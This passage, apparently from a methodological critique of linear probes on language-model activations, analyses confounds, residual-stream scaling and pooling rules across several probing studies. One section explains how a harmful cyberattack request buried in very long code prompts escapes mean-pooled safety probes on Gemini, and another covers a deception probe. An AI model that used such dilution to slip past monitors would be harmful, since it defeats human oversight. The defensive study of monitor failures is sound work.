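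The probes' 17-point lead over TF-IDF shows that they use something TF-IDF can't, but much of that lead could come from synonyms and phrasing. TF-IDF ignores word order and treats every word as unrelated to every other, so a classifier that sees "design" in its 940 or so training questions learns nothing about "devise". A language model's activations already place such words close together.

The paper has no test that removes or masks the question verbs, and no baseline built on static word vectors such as fastText's, which would capture synonyms. It also has no control task like the one Hewitt and Liang proposed. Such a task could assign each question verb a random level and measure how well the probe learns the assignment.

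Another important omission is a test on questions from a different source. In *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification*, Faraji, Molavi and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on each of five question datasets and tested them on the other four. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall. A TF-IDF classifier that gives extra weight to verbs scored 0.68 to 0.82 on held-out questions from its own dataset, but its score fell by 0.25 on average on the other datasets. A finetuned BERT's score fell by 0.28, and the version that scored 0.91 on its own dataset scored only 0.52 to 0.68 on the others.

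Faraji and colleagues attribute the drop to subjective labels, since teachers apply the taxonomy differently. This is probably only part of the explanation. GPT-5 scored between 0.71 and 0.76 on all five datasets without seeing any examples, while the transferred classifiers averaged just over 0.5, so the labels have enough in common for a classifier to do much better than those did. Linear probes on frozen activations might transfer better than a finetuned BERT, but 90% accuracy within one dataset is weak evidence that they would.

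Raimondi and Gabbrielli's data have a further confound because they combine textbook questions with student queries. Of the 903 textbook questions to which Hadifar and colleagues assign a level, 660 are Remember, 114 Understand, 110 Apply, 19 Analyze, and none Evaluate or Create. So all 376 questions at the top two levels appear to have come from students, and a probe that distinguishes textbook prose from student queries could rule out those levels for every textbook question. Raimondi and Gabbrielli say that mixing the sources reduces the risk of overfitting to a template. But that only works if each source supplies the levels in similar proportions, and they don't report the proportions.

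Raimondi and Gabbrielli also point out that the probes mostly confuse neighbouring levels and never confuse Remember with Create, whereas the text baselines' errors are more scattered. They take this as a sign that the models represent the order of the taxonomy. The same pattern could arise if most Remember questions came from textbooks and all Create questions from students. The main exception is that the probes confuse Apply with Create, which are three levels apart. Raimondi and Gabbrielli suggest that questions at both levels often use imperative instructions. If so, the probes rely at least partly on phrasing.

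They also compared question length across levels. The differences narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053), which is weak evidence that length doesn't matter.

### Why a readable direction stays readable

Even if the probes do detect cognitive level, the plateau doesn't show that later layers do anything with it. Let x_ℓ be the last token's vector after layer ℓ, and let u_k be everything that layer k adds to it. For a later layer L and a probe direction w,

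w · x_L = w · x_ℓ + w · u_(ℓ+1) + … + w · u_L

If the later layers add nothing along w, or add the same amount for every question, the gap between two levels at layer ℓ remains at layer L, whether or not any layer in between uses it. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes the same mechanism for small changes to the residual stream. Each attention or MLP step multiplies a small change by I + J, where J is the step's response and the identity matrix I passes the change on unaltered.

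Layers can also remove information. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes how one component writes a vector b to the residual stream, later components read it, and another component then erases it by writing a negative version of it. The paper measures how much of b remains in a residual stream vector a with the projection ratio (a · b) / ‖b‖², which is 1 when all of b is present and 0 when none is.

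*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) compares each layer's output in Llama 3.1 70B with the residual stream it is added to. After the first few layers, outputs in the first half of the network mostly point against the stream, which suggests that they erase features. Around the middle, outputs start to point with the stream, which suggests that later layers strengthen existing features. Later layers may therefore refine some representations, but the comparison uses the whole residual stream, so it isn't evidence that they refine the representation of cognitive level in particular.

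The plateau therefore supports the claim that information about the labels remains available, but not that later layers use or refine it. It also doesn't rule out recomputation. One way to investigate refinement is to measure w · u_k at each later layer and see whether it widens the gap between levels. Testing whether later layers use the information would require erasing the subspace that carries the label.

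### Growing distances and a higher predicted level

As evidence for refinement, Raimondi and Gabbrielli compare the average activation vectors of neighbouring cognitive levels. The Euclidean distance between these averages grows with depth, slowly at first and then sharply from around the onset layer. They present this as confirmation that doesn't depend on a probe.

But the residual stream itself also tends to grow. The squared length of x + u is

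‖x + u‖² = ‖x‖² + 2(x · u) + ‖u‖²

so the vector gets longer unless u points far enough against x. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) identifies this as a built-in bias of residual networks, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites work that found exponential growth across the layers of several language models. If every vector doubles in length, so does the distance between the averages, but the levels are no easier to separate. A fairer measure would divide this distance by the spread of the questions within each level. Raimondi and Gabbrielli normalised the activations before fitting their probes, and probe accuracy stayed flat. Growing distances with flat accuracy are what growth in scale would produce by itself.

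They also tried steering one model towards Create, by adding a multiple of the difference between the average Create vector and the average vector of the question's own level. The predicted level rose by about 1 to 1.5 on average. As with the steering success rate of Gao and colleagues, this was measured with a probe. If the probe reads a later layer than the altered one, the residual stream can simply carry the added vector there.

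Raimondi and Gabbrielli acknowledge that a change in the probe's prediction is not enough to establish a causal role. In their examples of generated text, steering at layer 5 changed a continuation about the differences between two kinds of graph into one about interpreting the data. Steering at layer 20 made the text degenerate into repeated words, yet the probe still predicted a higher cognitive level.

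### When accuracy has no room to rise

Accuracy near the ceiling can't show further improvement. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied this problem in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, using 37 saved versions of OLMo-2 1B from its first 36,000 training steps. A linear probe at each of the 16 layers classified sentences as morally loaded ("She betrayed the woman") or neutral ("She greeted the woman"). Average accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and then stayed flat.

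Reblitz-Richardson's alternative, fragility, measures how much noise a trained probe tolerates. The procedure adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the test activations. The critical noise, σ*, is the smallest σ in a preset list at which accuracy drops below 60%. A low σ* means the representation is fragile.

For a linear probe, σ* depends on how far the examples are from the hyperplane. If example i is at distance m_i on the correct side, the probe still classifies it correctly with probability Φ(m_i / σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all examples were at the same distance m, accuracy would drop to 60% when σ is about 4m. The examples can keep moving away from the hyperplane once the probe classifies them all correctly, so critical noise can still rise after accuracy reaches 100%.

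Scale is again a confound, because doubling every activation doubles the critical noise σ*. In OLMo-2 1B, activations were typically about eight times as large in the late layers as in the early ones. At step 36,000, critical noise was about seven times as high in the late layers, but the ratio was close to two after Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations. Rescaling also removed most of the change over training. Average critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000 in raw units, but only rose from 13.8 to 15.0 after rescaling. So in this model, fragility after rescaling was nearly as flat as accuracy between those steps.

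Fragility did distinguish between models in a finetuning experiment. Reblitz-Richardson finetuned the step-1,000 version on three kinds of text and then probed each result.

| Finetuning text in Reblitz-Richardson | Peak probe accuracy | Fragile layers, of 16 | Mean critical noise, raw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fables and fairy tales | 74.0% | 6 | 7.38 |
| Repeated moral statements ("Stealing is wrong") | 75.0% | 10 | 5.63 |
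| General text by Darwin | 75.0% | 7 | 6.94 |

Accuracy was almost identical, but the model trained on repeated moral statements was more fragile. Its activations were about 10% smaller on average. In a later analysis that corrected for this, it was still the most fragile, but the difference shrank by about two thirds. The remaining difference from the fable model was 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.91). This is suggestive at best, because there was only one finetuning run for each kind of text.

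For a harder test, Reblitz-Richardson also required a probe to beat a TF-IDF baseline by at least 10 percentage points. The test uses pairs of sentences that share an action but differ in its moral quality, such as "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" and the same sentence with "humiliate" in place of "protect". TF-IDF scored 63%. The probe met the requirement at step 36,000, where it averaged 77%, but fell short with 71% at step 5,000, where Reblitz-Richardson dates the onset.

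The probes for Bloom's taxonomy would easily meet this standard, even though their lead could come from a richer use of wording. Reblitz-Richardson relies more on a transfer test, training the probe on three types of sentence pair and testing it on a fourth that shares almost none of their contrasting words. The probe scored 84.8% on the fully trained model, while a word-count classifier scored 59.8%.

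This rules out memorisation of particular words, but a probe might still rely on single words by detecting whether they are pleasant, like "protect", "safe" and "innocent", or unpleasant, like "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty". This shortcut would fail on some pairs, such as giving bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. A baseline using static word vectors would show how much of the probe's accuracy the shortcut could explain.

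### Separability that fades after use

In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) found that accuracy can stay high while another measure of separability falls. They had Ministral 3 8B Reasoning solve 256 nested true-or-false expressions with up to 31 operations each, writing out one operation at a time. At fixed points in the written solution, they grouped the activations by the correct answer to a given operation and measured how separable the two groups were.

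Their measure is manifold capacity. Project the activations onto a random subspace, and let N* be roughly the number of dimensions it needs for a hyperplane to still separate the groups. Capacity is then

α = 2 / N*

By Cover's counting result, 256 points with random binary labels need about 128 dimensions on average to be linearly separable, which gives a capacity of about 0.016. If the label accounts for much of the variation among the activations, far fewer dimensions are enough and capacity is higher.

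Capacity for an operation's answer peaked just before the model wrote that answer, then fell quickly to near the random baseline. It rose again, but less, when a later operation used the answer. Yet linear probes could still read the answer with over 90% accuracy during the next two operations. Chun and colleagues call this the difference between "retention" and "readiness".

A probe with access to every dimension can still use low-variance directions, but in a random subspace other variation masks them. So separability measured by capacity fades after the model has used the information, while separability measured by probe accuracy lasts much longer.

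Part of this fading happens from one token to the next, where an earlier answer persists only if attention carries it forward. But Chun and colleagues also found that layers differed at the same position. After the model had written an answer, capacity stayed elevated in the early layers and dropped in the middle ones, while probe accuracy fell only slightly. A plot of accuracy by layer at that position would look much like a plateau.

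The same rise and fall appeared when the model checked descriptions of applicants against eligibility rules. Chun and colleagues also told the model to mask earlier answers in its written working. Capacity for those answers still rose again, so the second rise isn't just preparation to write them down. This makes it more likely that high capacity is related to computation. However, they did not alter the activations along the separating directions, so they haven't shown that the model needs the high capacity to combine the answers.

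Capacity could similarly decline with depth despite the plateau in Raimondi and Gabbrielli's probe accuracy. Measuring capacity for cognitive level at each question's last token in every layer would show whether it does.

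## How pooling over tokens shapes the result

A pooling rule turns the vectors of a text's tokens into one vector or one score for the probe. Raimondi and Gabbrielli probed the last token of each exam question, while Zhou and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of each film review. This difference makes their depth curves hard to compare, because the pooling rule can make a curve flat or rising even when the model and the concept stay the same.

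### The main pooling rules

Let h_1, …, h_T be the vectors of a text's T tokens at one layer. The two most common rules are

last token: h_T

mean: (1/T) Σ h_i

For a linear probe with weights w and bias b, averaging the vectors gives the same result as averaging the scores of the separate tokens:

w · [(1/T) Σ h_i] + b = (1/T) Σ (w · h_i + b)

With max pooling, the order of pooling and scoring matters. If pooling comes first, it takes the largest value in each dimension, so the pooled vector can combine values from many tokens. If scoring comes first, the probe scores each token and only the highest score is kept, max_i (w · h_i + b), so the result depends on a single token.

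Attention pooling replaces the equal weights of the mean with learned ones:

pooled vector = Σ a_i h_i, where a_i = exp(q · h_i) / Σ_j exp(q · h_j)

Training fits the vector q together with the probe. If q is zero, every token has the same weight and the result is the mean. If q · h_i is much higher for one token than for the rest, the result is close to that token's vector. Because the weights depend on the activations, the classifier as a whole is no longer linear.

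Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, also use covariance pooling. Their probes estimate whether a model's forecast of a real-world event is correct. Trained matrices L and R reduce each vector to a few numbers, and the rule averages the products of those numbers:

(1/T) Σ (Lᵀh_i)(Rᵀh_i)ᵀ

The result reflects which features occur together at the same token, information that a plain average loses. Sarfati and colleagues argue that pooling recovers information that no single token position contains.

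### A bag of words at layer 0

Let layer 0 mean the token embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up before the first attention step. (This is one step earlier than the layer 0 in the results of Zhou and colleagues.) Write e_v for the embedding of vocabulary item v, and c_v for the number of times v occurs in the text. In a model that doesn't add position vectors, the mean is

(1/T) Σ h_i = Σ_v (c_v / T) e_v

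and the probe's score is

Σ_v (c_v / T)(w · e_v) + b

A mean-pooled linear probe at layer 0 is a bag-of-words classifier. Each vocabulary item v has a fixed weight, w · e_v, and the probe's score averages these weights over the tokens in the input. The probe therefore can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

A mean-pooled probe on the embeddings has to derive all its word weights from the d numbers in w, whereas an ordinary bag-of-words classifier can set each word's weight freely. In Llama-3.1-8B, w has 4,096 numbers for about 128,000 vocabulary items, so tokens with similar embeddings get similar weights. The probe can therefore pick up synonyms. It would serve as the static-word-vector baseline that Raimondi and Gabbrielli's study lacks, and it takes very little compute to run.

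Some models, including BERT and GPT-2, add a position vector p_i to each embedding. The mean then includes the term (1/T) Σ p_i, which depends only on the length of the text. The probe can therefore use length, but still not word order.

The word counts remain after layer 0 because the mean embedding is still one term in the mean at every later layer. If vocabulary alone separates two classes, mean pooling tends to give a high, flat accuracy curve unless later layers cancel that information.

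### How information reaches the last token

At layer 0, the last token's vector depends only on which token it is, so if every prompt ends in a question mark, a probe on that vector can't do better than chance. If the endings vary, the probe can learn which final tokens go with which label, but nothing else about the text.

The first attention step changes this. An attention layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel. In a model without added position vectors, each head adds to the last token's vector

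Σ_j a_j M e_j

where e_j is now the embedding of the token at position j, a_j is the head's attention weight on that position, and M is a fixed matrix. (Most models normalise the embeddings first, which only replaces each token's embedding with another fixed vector.) If the head spreads its attention evenly, this sum is M times the mean embedding. The last token then receives a version of the same bag of words that the mean-pooled probe could read at layer 0. Accuracy at the last token can jump within one layer even if the model has done nothing more than average its input.

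If every film review in a dataset contains either "superb" or "dreadful" and ends in a full stop, a mean-pooled probe can be 100% accurate at layer 0 and stay there. A last-token probe starts at 50% and reaches 100% once attention has moved information about the decisive word to the full stop's position. The two accuracy curves have different shapes even though both probes test for the same concept in the same model.

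This could explain part of the early rise in Raimondi and Gabbrielli's curves. The same explanation could apply to a published depth curve for types of reasoning, which was also measured at the last token. To check, a researcher can plot the mean-pooled curve next to the last-token one. If the mean-pooled probe is already accurate at layer 0, the rise at the last token is weak evidence that the network computes the concept.

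Researchers can also choose which tokens to pool so that word counts are useless at layer 0. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained a deception probe on pairs of prompts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One system prompt in each pair describes the assistant as honest and the other as deceptive, and both prompts then continue with the same unfinished true statement. Bajwa and Poesio pooled only over the tokens of the statement, 7 of the 56 tokens in their example. If they had averaged over the whole prompt, the probe could have used the word "deceptive" to tell the prompts apart.

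The statement's embeddings are the same in both prompts, so no pooling rule can separate the classes at layer 0. Any accuracy at later layers must come from information that attention moved from the system prompt. But that information might be little more than a copy of the word "deceptive", so the design alone doesn't show that the probe detects an intention to deceive.

### When averaging helps and when it hides a signal

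An invented example shows why the best rule depends on how a concept is spread over the text. Suppose that each token's score along the probe's direction has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over T tokens reduces the noise to 1/√T. If the concept raises the scores of k tokens by δ, it raises the mean by kδ/T. The distance between the two classes, in standard deviations of the mean, is

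separation = (kδ/T) / (1/√T) = kδ/√T

A register such as legal prose might raise all 400 tokens of a text by 0.5. The separation is then 400 × 0.5 / 20 = 10, although any single token is weak evidence of the register. A concept that depends on a short phrase might raise only 4 tokens, but by 8. Each of those tokens stands out, yet the separation of the means is only 4 × 8 / 20 = 1.6. In a text of 4,000 tokens with the same phrase, the separation falls to 0.5.

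A separation of D corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(D/√2), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares the mean with two other pooling rules, assuming that the last token is not part of the phrase.

| AUROC in the invented example | 0.5 on all 400 tokens | 8 on 4 of 400 tokens | 8 on 4 of 4,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Last token | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
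| Highest token score | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Taking the highest score works well for the short phrase because noise alone rarely gets close to 8. The highest of 400 noise values is typically about 2.9, and the highest of 4,000 is about 3.6. For the register, taking the highest score discards most of the evidence because it uses only one of the 400 tokens.

Unlike in this example, the noise in real activations isn't independent, because tokens in the same text share a topic and a style. If every pair of tokens has a noise correlation of only 0.01, the register's separation falls from 10 to about 4.5. Attention also spreads information from one token to others. If later layers raise 200 of the tokens after the phrase by 0.5 each, the separation for the short phrase in the 400-token text grows from 1.6 to 6.6. So a mean-pooled curve can also rise with depth because a local cue has spread to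 more positions.

Tokens that carry no information also dilute the mean. In another of Bajwa and Poesio's datasets, on detecting high-stakes situations, 53% of the tokens in a training example belonged to the chat template and were the same in both classes. They left these tokens out of the pooling because the tokens weakened the signal. In the invented example, if 53% of the tokens were pure noise, removing them would raise the separation by a factor of 1/√0.47, or about 1.5.

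### A benchmark of 19 pooling rules

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts, including academic tone, sentiment, hedging and causation, in the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Most passages were 300 to 500 tokens long, and most concepts had about 700 training passages per class. For each model, Agarwal used a single layer, whichever of three candidates worked best with mean pooling.

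Averaged over concepts and models, the best pooling rule had an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.770 for the mean, 0.764 for the last token, and 0.748 for the highest value in each dimension. The method used to compute the probe's direction had a much larger effect, with a gap of 0.15 between the best and worst methods.

The ranking of the two most common rules also depends on the model. The last token scored higher than the mean in Llama (0.777 to 0.767) but lower in Mistral (0.751 to 0.768). Agarwal reports a highly significant difference between the rules overall (p = 2 × 10⁻³⁶), but several rules are bad, which makes such a result easy to get. Two rules differ significantly from each other only if their average ranks are at least 8.07 places apart. By the published ranks, the best rule is 8.42 places ahead of the last token, just above that threshold, while the mean is only 6.15 places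 ahead of the last token, which is below it.

It is also hard to explain why the winning rule, hierarchical pooling, beat the plain mean. The rule splits a passage into four equal chunks, averages each chunk and then averages the four results, which gives the plain mean when the chunks are exactly equal. Rounding can leave the last chunk up to three tokens short, but in a passage of 300 tokens or more, this gives its tokens at most about 4% extra weight. That is very unlikely to produce differences like the one for conditionality (whether a passage contains conditional statements) in Llama, where hierarchical pooling scored 0.492 and the mean scored 0.416. The code may therefore do something other than the published formula.

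A similar problem affects a rule that is defined as picking one token at random. It scored 0.417 for conditionality in Llama, almost exactly the same as the mean, and the two rules also score nearly the same on other concepts. A single random token should do much worse than the mean on a concept spread across the text, so this rule probably averages many tokens.

Agarwal argues that pooling matters most for six concepts of medium difficulty, and reports that hierarchical pooling beats the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 for each concept in each model. The detailed results contradict this for at least two of the six. In Llama, hierarchical pooling leads by only 0.007 for frustration and trails by 0.200 for conditionality. The benchmark is good evidence that no pooling rule is best for every concept, but weak evidence for adopting the rule that scored best on it.

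### Why some concepts looked easy and others impossible

Results varied far more between concepts than between pooling rules. Academic tone, bureaucratic style and code documentation all averaged above 0.90, even with the worst rules included. With mean pooling in Llama, each scored at least 0.999. Agarwal describes the results for causation, contrast, hedging, legal formality and negation density as near chance, and concludes that the models don't represent these five concepts in a usable way at the chosen layers.

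However, the easy and hard concepts also differ in where the negative examples came from.

| Negatives in Agarwal's benchmark | Concepts | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From a different dataset | Academic tone, bureaucratic style, code documentation, narrative, depression | Above 0.90 |
| From a different dataset | Numerical precision | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| From the same datasets, filtered by keyword | Planning | 0.96 |
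| From the same datasets, with a different label | Sentiment, toxicity, deference | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| Rewrites of the positive passages | Frustration, conditionality | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| Rewrites of the positive passages | Causation, hedging, contrast, legal formality | 0.39 to 0.41 |

For academic tone, the positives are abstracts of scientific papers and the negatives are Reddit posts. For bureaucratic style, the positives are US bills and the negatives are Yelp reviews. A probe can separate these texts by topic, vocabulary or layout without detecting register. For causation, each negative is the positive passage with its explicit causal connectives removed, so the two differ in only a few tokens out of several hundred, and the probe cannot use topic or layout to separate them.

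Agarwal required most concepts to draw on at least three kinds of source, so that a probe couldn't just learn one source's vocabulary. This doesn't help if the positive and negative examples come from different sources, and the source list shows only two datasets for each of the three register concepts.

One result suggests how easy it was to identify the source. In these models, the first token is a start marker that is the same for every passage, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a probe on the start marker should have an AUROC of 0.5 at any depth. Agarwal's first-token rule scored 0.50, but a second rule with the same formula scored 0.66. Most likely, the second rule uses the first token of the actual text, where attention can add information only from the start marker. If so, the opening word or part of a word was enough for an AUROC in Llama of 0.84 for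 academic tone, 0.87 for bureaucratic style, 0.93 for code documentation and 0.99 for depression. The first word may well reveal which dataset a 400-token passage came from, though no one could judge the passage's tone from it.

The scores for the hard concepts are also strange because, at 0.39 to 0.41, they are well below chance. The 95% margin for a single test fold is only about 0.03, so these probes consistently ranked negatives above positives. If a probe found no signal, or if averaging diluted the signal, its score should be close to 0.5.

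The rewriting may explain this. Agarwal used five-fold cross-validation and doesn't mention keeping both versions of a passage in the same fold. With a random split, the other version of a test passage would be in the training data, with the opposite label, four times out of five. A probe that partly memorises its training passages would then tend to mislabel the test passage. This effect should dominate when the real signal is weak, as with a few missing connectives, and matter less when the signal is strong, as with frustration.

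The results for conditionality in Llama fit this explanation. Averaging over more tokens makes the two versions of a passage more alike, and AUROC fell from 0.75 for the last 4 tokens to 0.69 for the last 8, 0.59 for the last 16 and 0.42 for all tokens. Other concepts don't show such a clear pattern, so the explanation remains uncertain. Repeating the analysis with each pair kept within one fold would show whether it is correct.

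Until then, the benchmark doesn't show that register is easier to read from activations than syntax. A fair comparison would build the negatives the same way for both, for example by rewriting the scientific abstracts in a conversational tone without changing their content.

### Detection and steering in the same benchmark

Agarwal also steered each model along the directions that the pooling rules produced. A BERT classifier counted the tokens in the generated text that expressed the concept. The score was the change in this count from unsteered text, as a share of all tokens. Most average changes were within 0.05 of zero. The rule that ranked second for detection had an effect near or below zero in Llama and Gemma.

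Agarwal attributes the gap to a fundamental limit in how the models represent these concepts. For the register concepts, the confound in the data is a simpler explanation. If a direction mostly separates congressional bills from restaurant reviews, we have little reason to expect that adding it will make an unrelated text more bureaucratic.

The choice of layer may also have weakened the steering. Agarwal selected layers for detection, and in Llama chose layer 31, apparently the last of 32. If the steering used the same layer, no later attention step could respond to the change. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection. In their tests on deception and high-stakes situations, directions from logistic regression were better for detection, while the difference between class means was better for steering. The reverse held for sycophancy,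 where a model agrees with a user's false belief. The best pooling rule also varied with the behaviour and the data.

### Finding one request in a million tokens

The dilution problem is most severe in very long texts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from activations in a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes mainly on short prompts and tested them on long ones, which they made by placing a harmful request before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code. Harmless test prompts made in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

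Suppose that a harmful request takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens. A mean-pooled probe gives it a weight of 1/9,000, so the score is almost entirely that of the surrounding code. Attention pooling can learn to give harmful tokens more weight, but short prompts don't teach it to give them enough. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it is sufficient to weight each harmful token nine times as heavily as the others for the request to receive half of the total weight. With the same ninefold preference, the request's share in the 900,000-token prompt is

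(100 × 9) / (100 × 9 + 899,900) ≈ 0.1%

To avoid this, Kramár and colleagues tested several rules based on a maximum. One takes a linear probe trained with mean pooling and replaces the mean when the probe is in use. It keeps a moving average of the token scores s_j,

m_j = 0.5 s_j + 0.5 m_(j−1)

and reports the highest m_j in the prompt. Another, called MultiMax, has several heads with separate weights, takes the highest token score for each head and adds them up. A third computes attention-weighted averages within windows of 10 tokens and reports the highest. MultiMax, the window rule and the attention probes also pass each vector through a small MLP first, so they are not linear probes.

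| Probe in Kramár and colleagues | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest window average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
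| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Comparing the two linear probes is most informative, because they use the same training method and differ only in how they combine token scores. Averaging the scores missed 99.1% of the long attacks, while taking the highest moving average missed 1.7%. A linear probe could therefore read the information at individual tokens, but averaging hid it, so the mean-pooled probe's failure is not evidence that the model's activations lacked the information.

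When a probe takes the maximum over tokens, each additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. This is probably why the 20-head MultiMax probe flagged 82.1% of the harmless long prompts.

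Averaging over a short window before taking the maximum removes some of the noise but preserves a run of several suspicious tokens. If the noise is independent across tokens, the moving average smooths it about as much as averaging over three tokens would, while the window rule averages over up to ten. This may partly explain why the window rule raised fewer false alarms.

Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues chose the window rule for their further experiments, although their results don't clearly favour it over its closest competitors. The difference between missing 1.7% and 3.0% of long attacks is probably only three prompts, since most of the percentages for missed long attacks correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 231. They also used validation data to select the best of 100 training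 runs for each probe, and they acknowledge wide error bars.

The training data also included hard negatives, which are harmless examples that closely resemble the target. Some were short requests, such as one to explain how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach or one to check code for vulnerabilities. Others were conversations about security that seem to be building towards an attack but never become malicious. A probe that detects only hacking vocabulary would flag both kinds. Most of Agarwal's register negatives, by contrast, differ from the positives in almost every respect.

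The pooling rule also affected results on the hard negatives. On these harmless conversations, the linear probe raised false alarms 8.2% of the time with mean pooling and 75.4% with the highest moving average. Under the second rule, a few suspicious tokens can trigger the probe even if the rest of the conversation is innocent. Kramár and colleagues don't report a probe trained without hard negatives, so it's unclear how much these examples reduced the reliance on vocabulary.

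## Reasoning types that a probe separates perfectly

In Agarwal's benchmark, the concepts that looked easiest to detect mostly had positive and negative examples from different datasets. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a case where each class came from its own dataset. They probed Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, for three types of reasoning. Deduction draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are true. Induction infers a general rule from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation for an observation.

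The probes separated the three reasoning types without error. Sahoo and colleagues concluded from a series of tests that the separation comes entirely from task format. They are right that the perfect score is no evidence of distinct reasoning types. But their tests can't show that format explains all of the separation, because the most important test would have given the same result if the model did represent reasoning type.

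### A rise from chance to 100%

The 750 tasks come from three benchmarks, 250 from each. Sahoo and colleagues labelled every task with the type of reasoning its benchmark is supposed to test.

| Benchmark | Label | Material | Options | Qwen3-14B's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LogiQA 2.0 | Deduction | A passage and a logic question about it | 4 | 73.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | Induction | A science question | 4 | 93.6% |
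| αNLI | Abduction | Two observations and possible explanations | 2 | 91.2% |

They switched off the model's hidden "thinking" text and took the last prompt token's vector at 41 points (the embeddings and the output of each layer). At each point they fitted a three-way logistic regression with five-fold cross-validation. Accuracy was near chance (33.3%) in the early layers, then rose steadily and reached 100% at layer 32. A permutation test with 5,000 shuffles of the labels gave p < 0.0002. This rules out luck but, like a coin-toss control, doesn't test what information the probe uses.

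Every prompt ends with the same line, "Your reasoning and answer:", so a last-token probe has to start at chance, as with the film reviews that all end in a full stop. Attention could then bring the number of options to the last token as easily as the type of reasoning. A mean-pooled probe could probably pick out αNLI at the embeddings, because only the other two benchmarks list options C and D. A curve like this could therefore easily be mistaken for a sign of an abstract concept forming late in the network.

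The slowness of the rise is harder to explain. Raimondi and Gabbrielli's probes for cognitive level, also at the last token, reached 90% by layer 2 of the smaller Qwen3-4B, and the dataset a task comes from should be at least as easy to read. The rise may be slow because the tokens just before the last one are also the same in every prompt, so attention to nearby positions adds little information at first. The probe's penalty on large weights may also matter, because the probe needs large weights to use the early layers' activations if they are small. Raimondi and Gabbrielli normalised the activations before fitting, while Sahoo and colleagues don't mention doing so.

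### When the label and the dataset are the same variable

The tasks labeled "deduction" are exactly the tasks from LogiQA, and the other two labels each match one dataset in the same way. Label and dataset are therefore perfectly confounded, so any difference between the benchmarks can produce a perfect score, including topic, vocabulary, length, the presence of a passage, the number of options and how hard the tasks are for the model.

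Sahoo and colleagues first tested their result by training a second probe to predict the dataset instead of the reasoning type. It also scored 100%. Each reasoning type came from a single dataset, so both probes had the same training examples in the same three groups, and their accuracies had to match whatever the model represents. Sahoo and colleagues recommend always reporting both accuracies, which is useful when labels and datasets overlap only in part, as in the exam questions that Raimondi and Gabbrielli collected from two sources.

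The labels are also doubtful. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) defines inductive reasoning as inferring a hypothesis from observed examples. A science question such as why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one provides no examples to generalise from, and a student would probably answer it by applying a known principle, which is closer to deduction. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping is imperfect and argue that this strengthens their case. If some ARC questions require deduction, a probe that detected the required reasoning would not put all 250 ARC questions in one class. I think this is their best argument, though they don't measure how many labels are wrong. The model could also represent reasoning type even if the probe relies on the dataset.

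### Removing the number of options

Sahoo and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the number of options alone and report an accuracy of 33.3%, which is puzzling because option count should be enough to classify 500 of the 750 tasks correctly (67%). Tasks with two options are always αNLI, so the classifier should get all 250 of those right. The other 500 tasks have four options and are split equally between two classes, so always guessing one of those classes gets 250 right. A classifier that gives the same answer for every task scores exactly 33.3%, so perhaps the recorded option count didn't vary, or the code contains a mistake. Sahoo and colleagues are right that option count is trivially exploitable, but they take the 33.3% as confirmation, and accuracy at chance doesn't support that claim.

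They also dropped αNLI and repeated the probe on the 500 four-option tasks. Accuracy was still nearly perfect, where guessing would give 50%, so the probe can separate LogiQA from ARC without using the number of options. It could be using vocabulary or topic, as Sahoo and colleagues suggest, or the type of reasoning, because each reasoning label still corresponds to a single dataset.

### Regressing out the dataset

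The main test removes format features from the activations. Sahoo and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to predict each task's layer-32 vector from its dataset, its number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5% for both reasoning type and dataset. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

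The fall follows from the design. If dataset is the only predictor and there is no penalty, the best prediction for a task is the average vector of its dataset. The remainder, or residual, is

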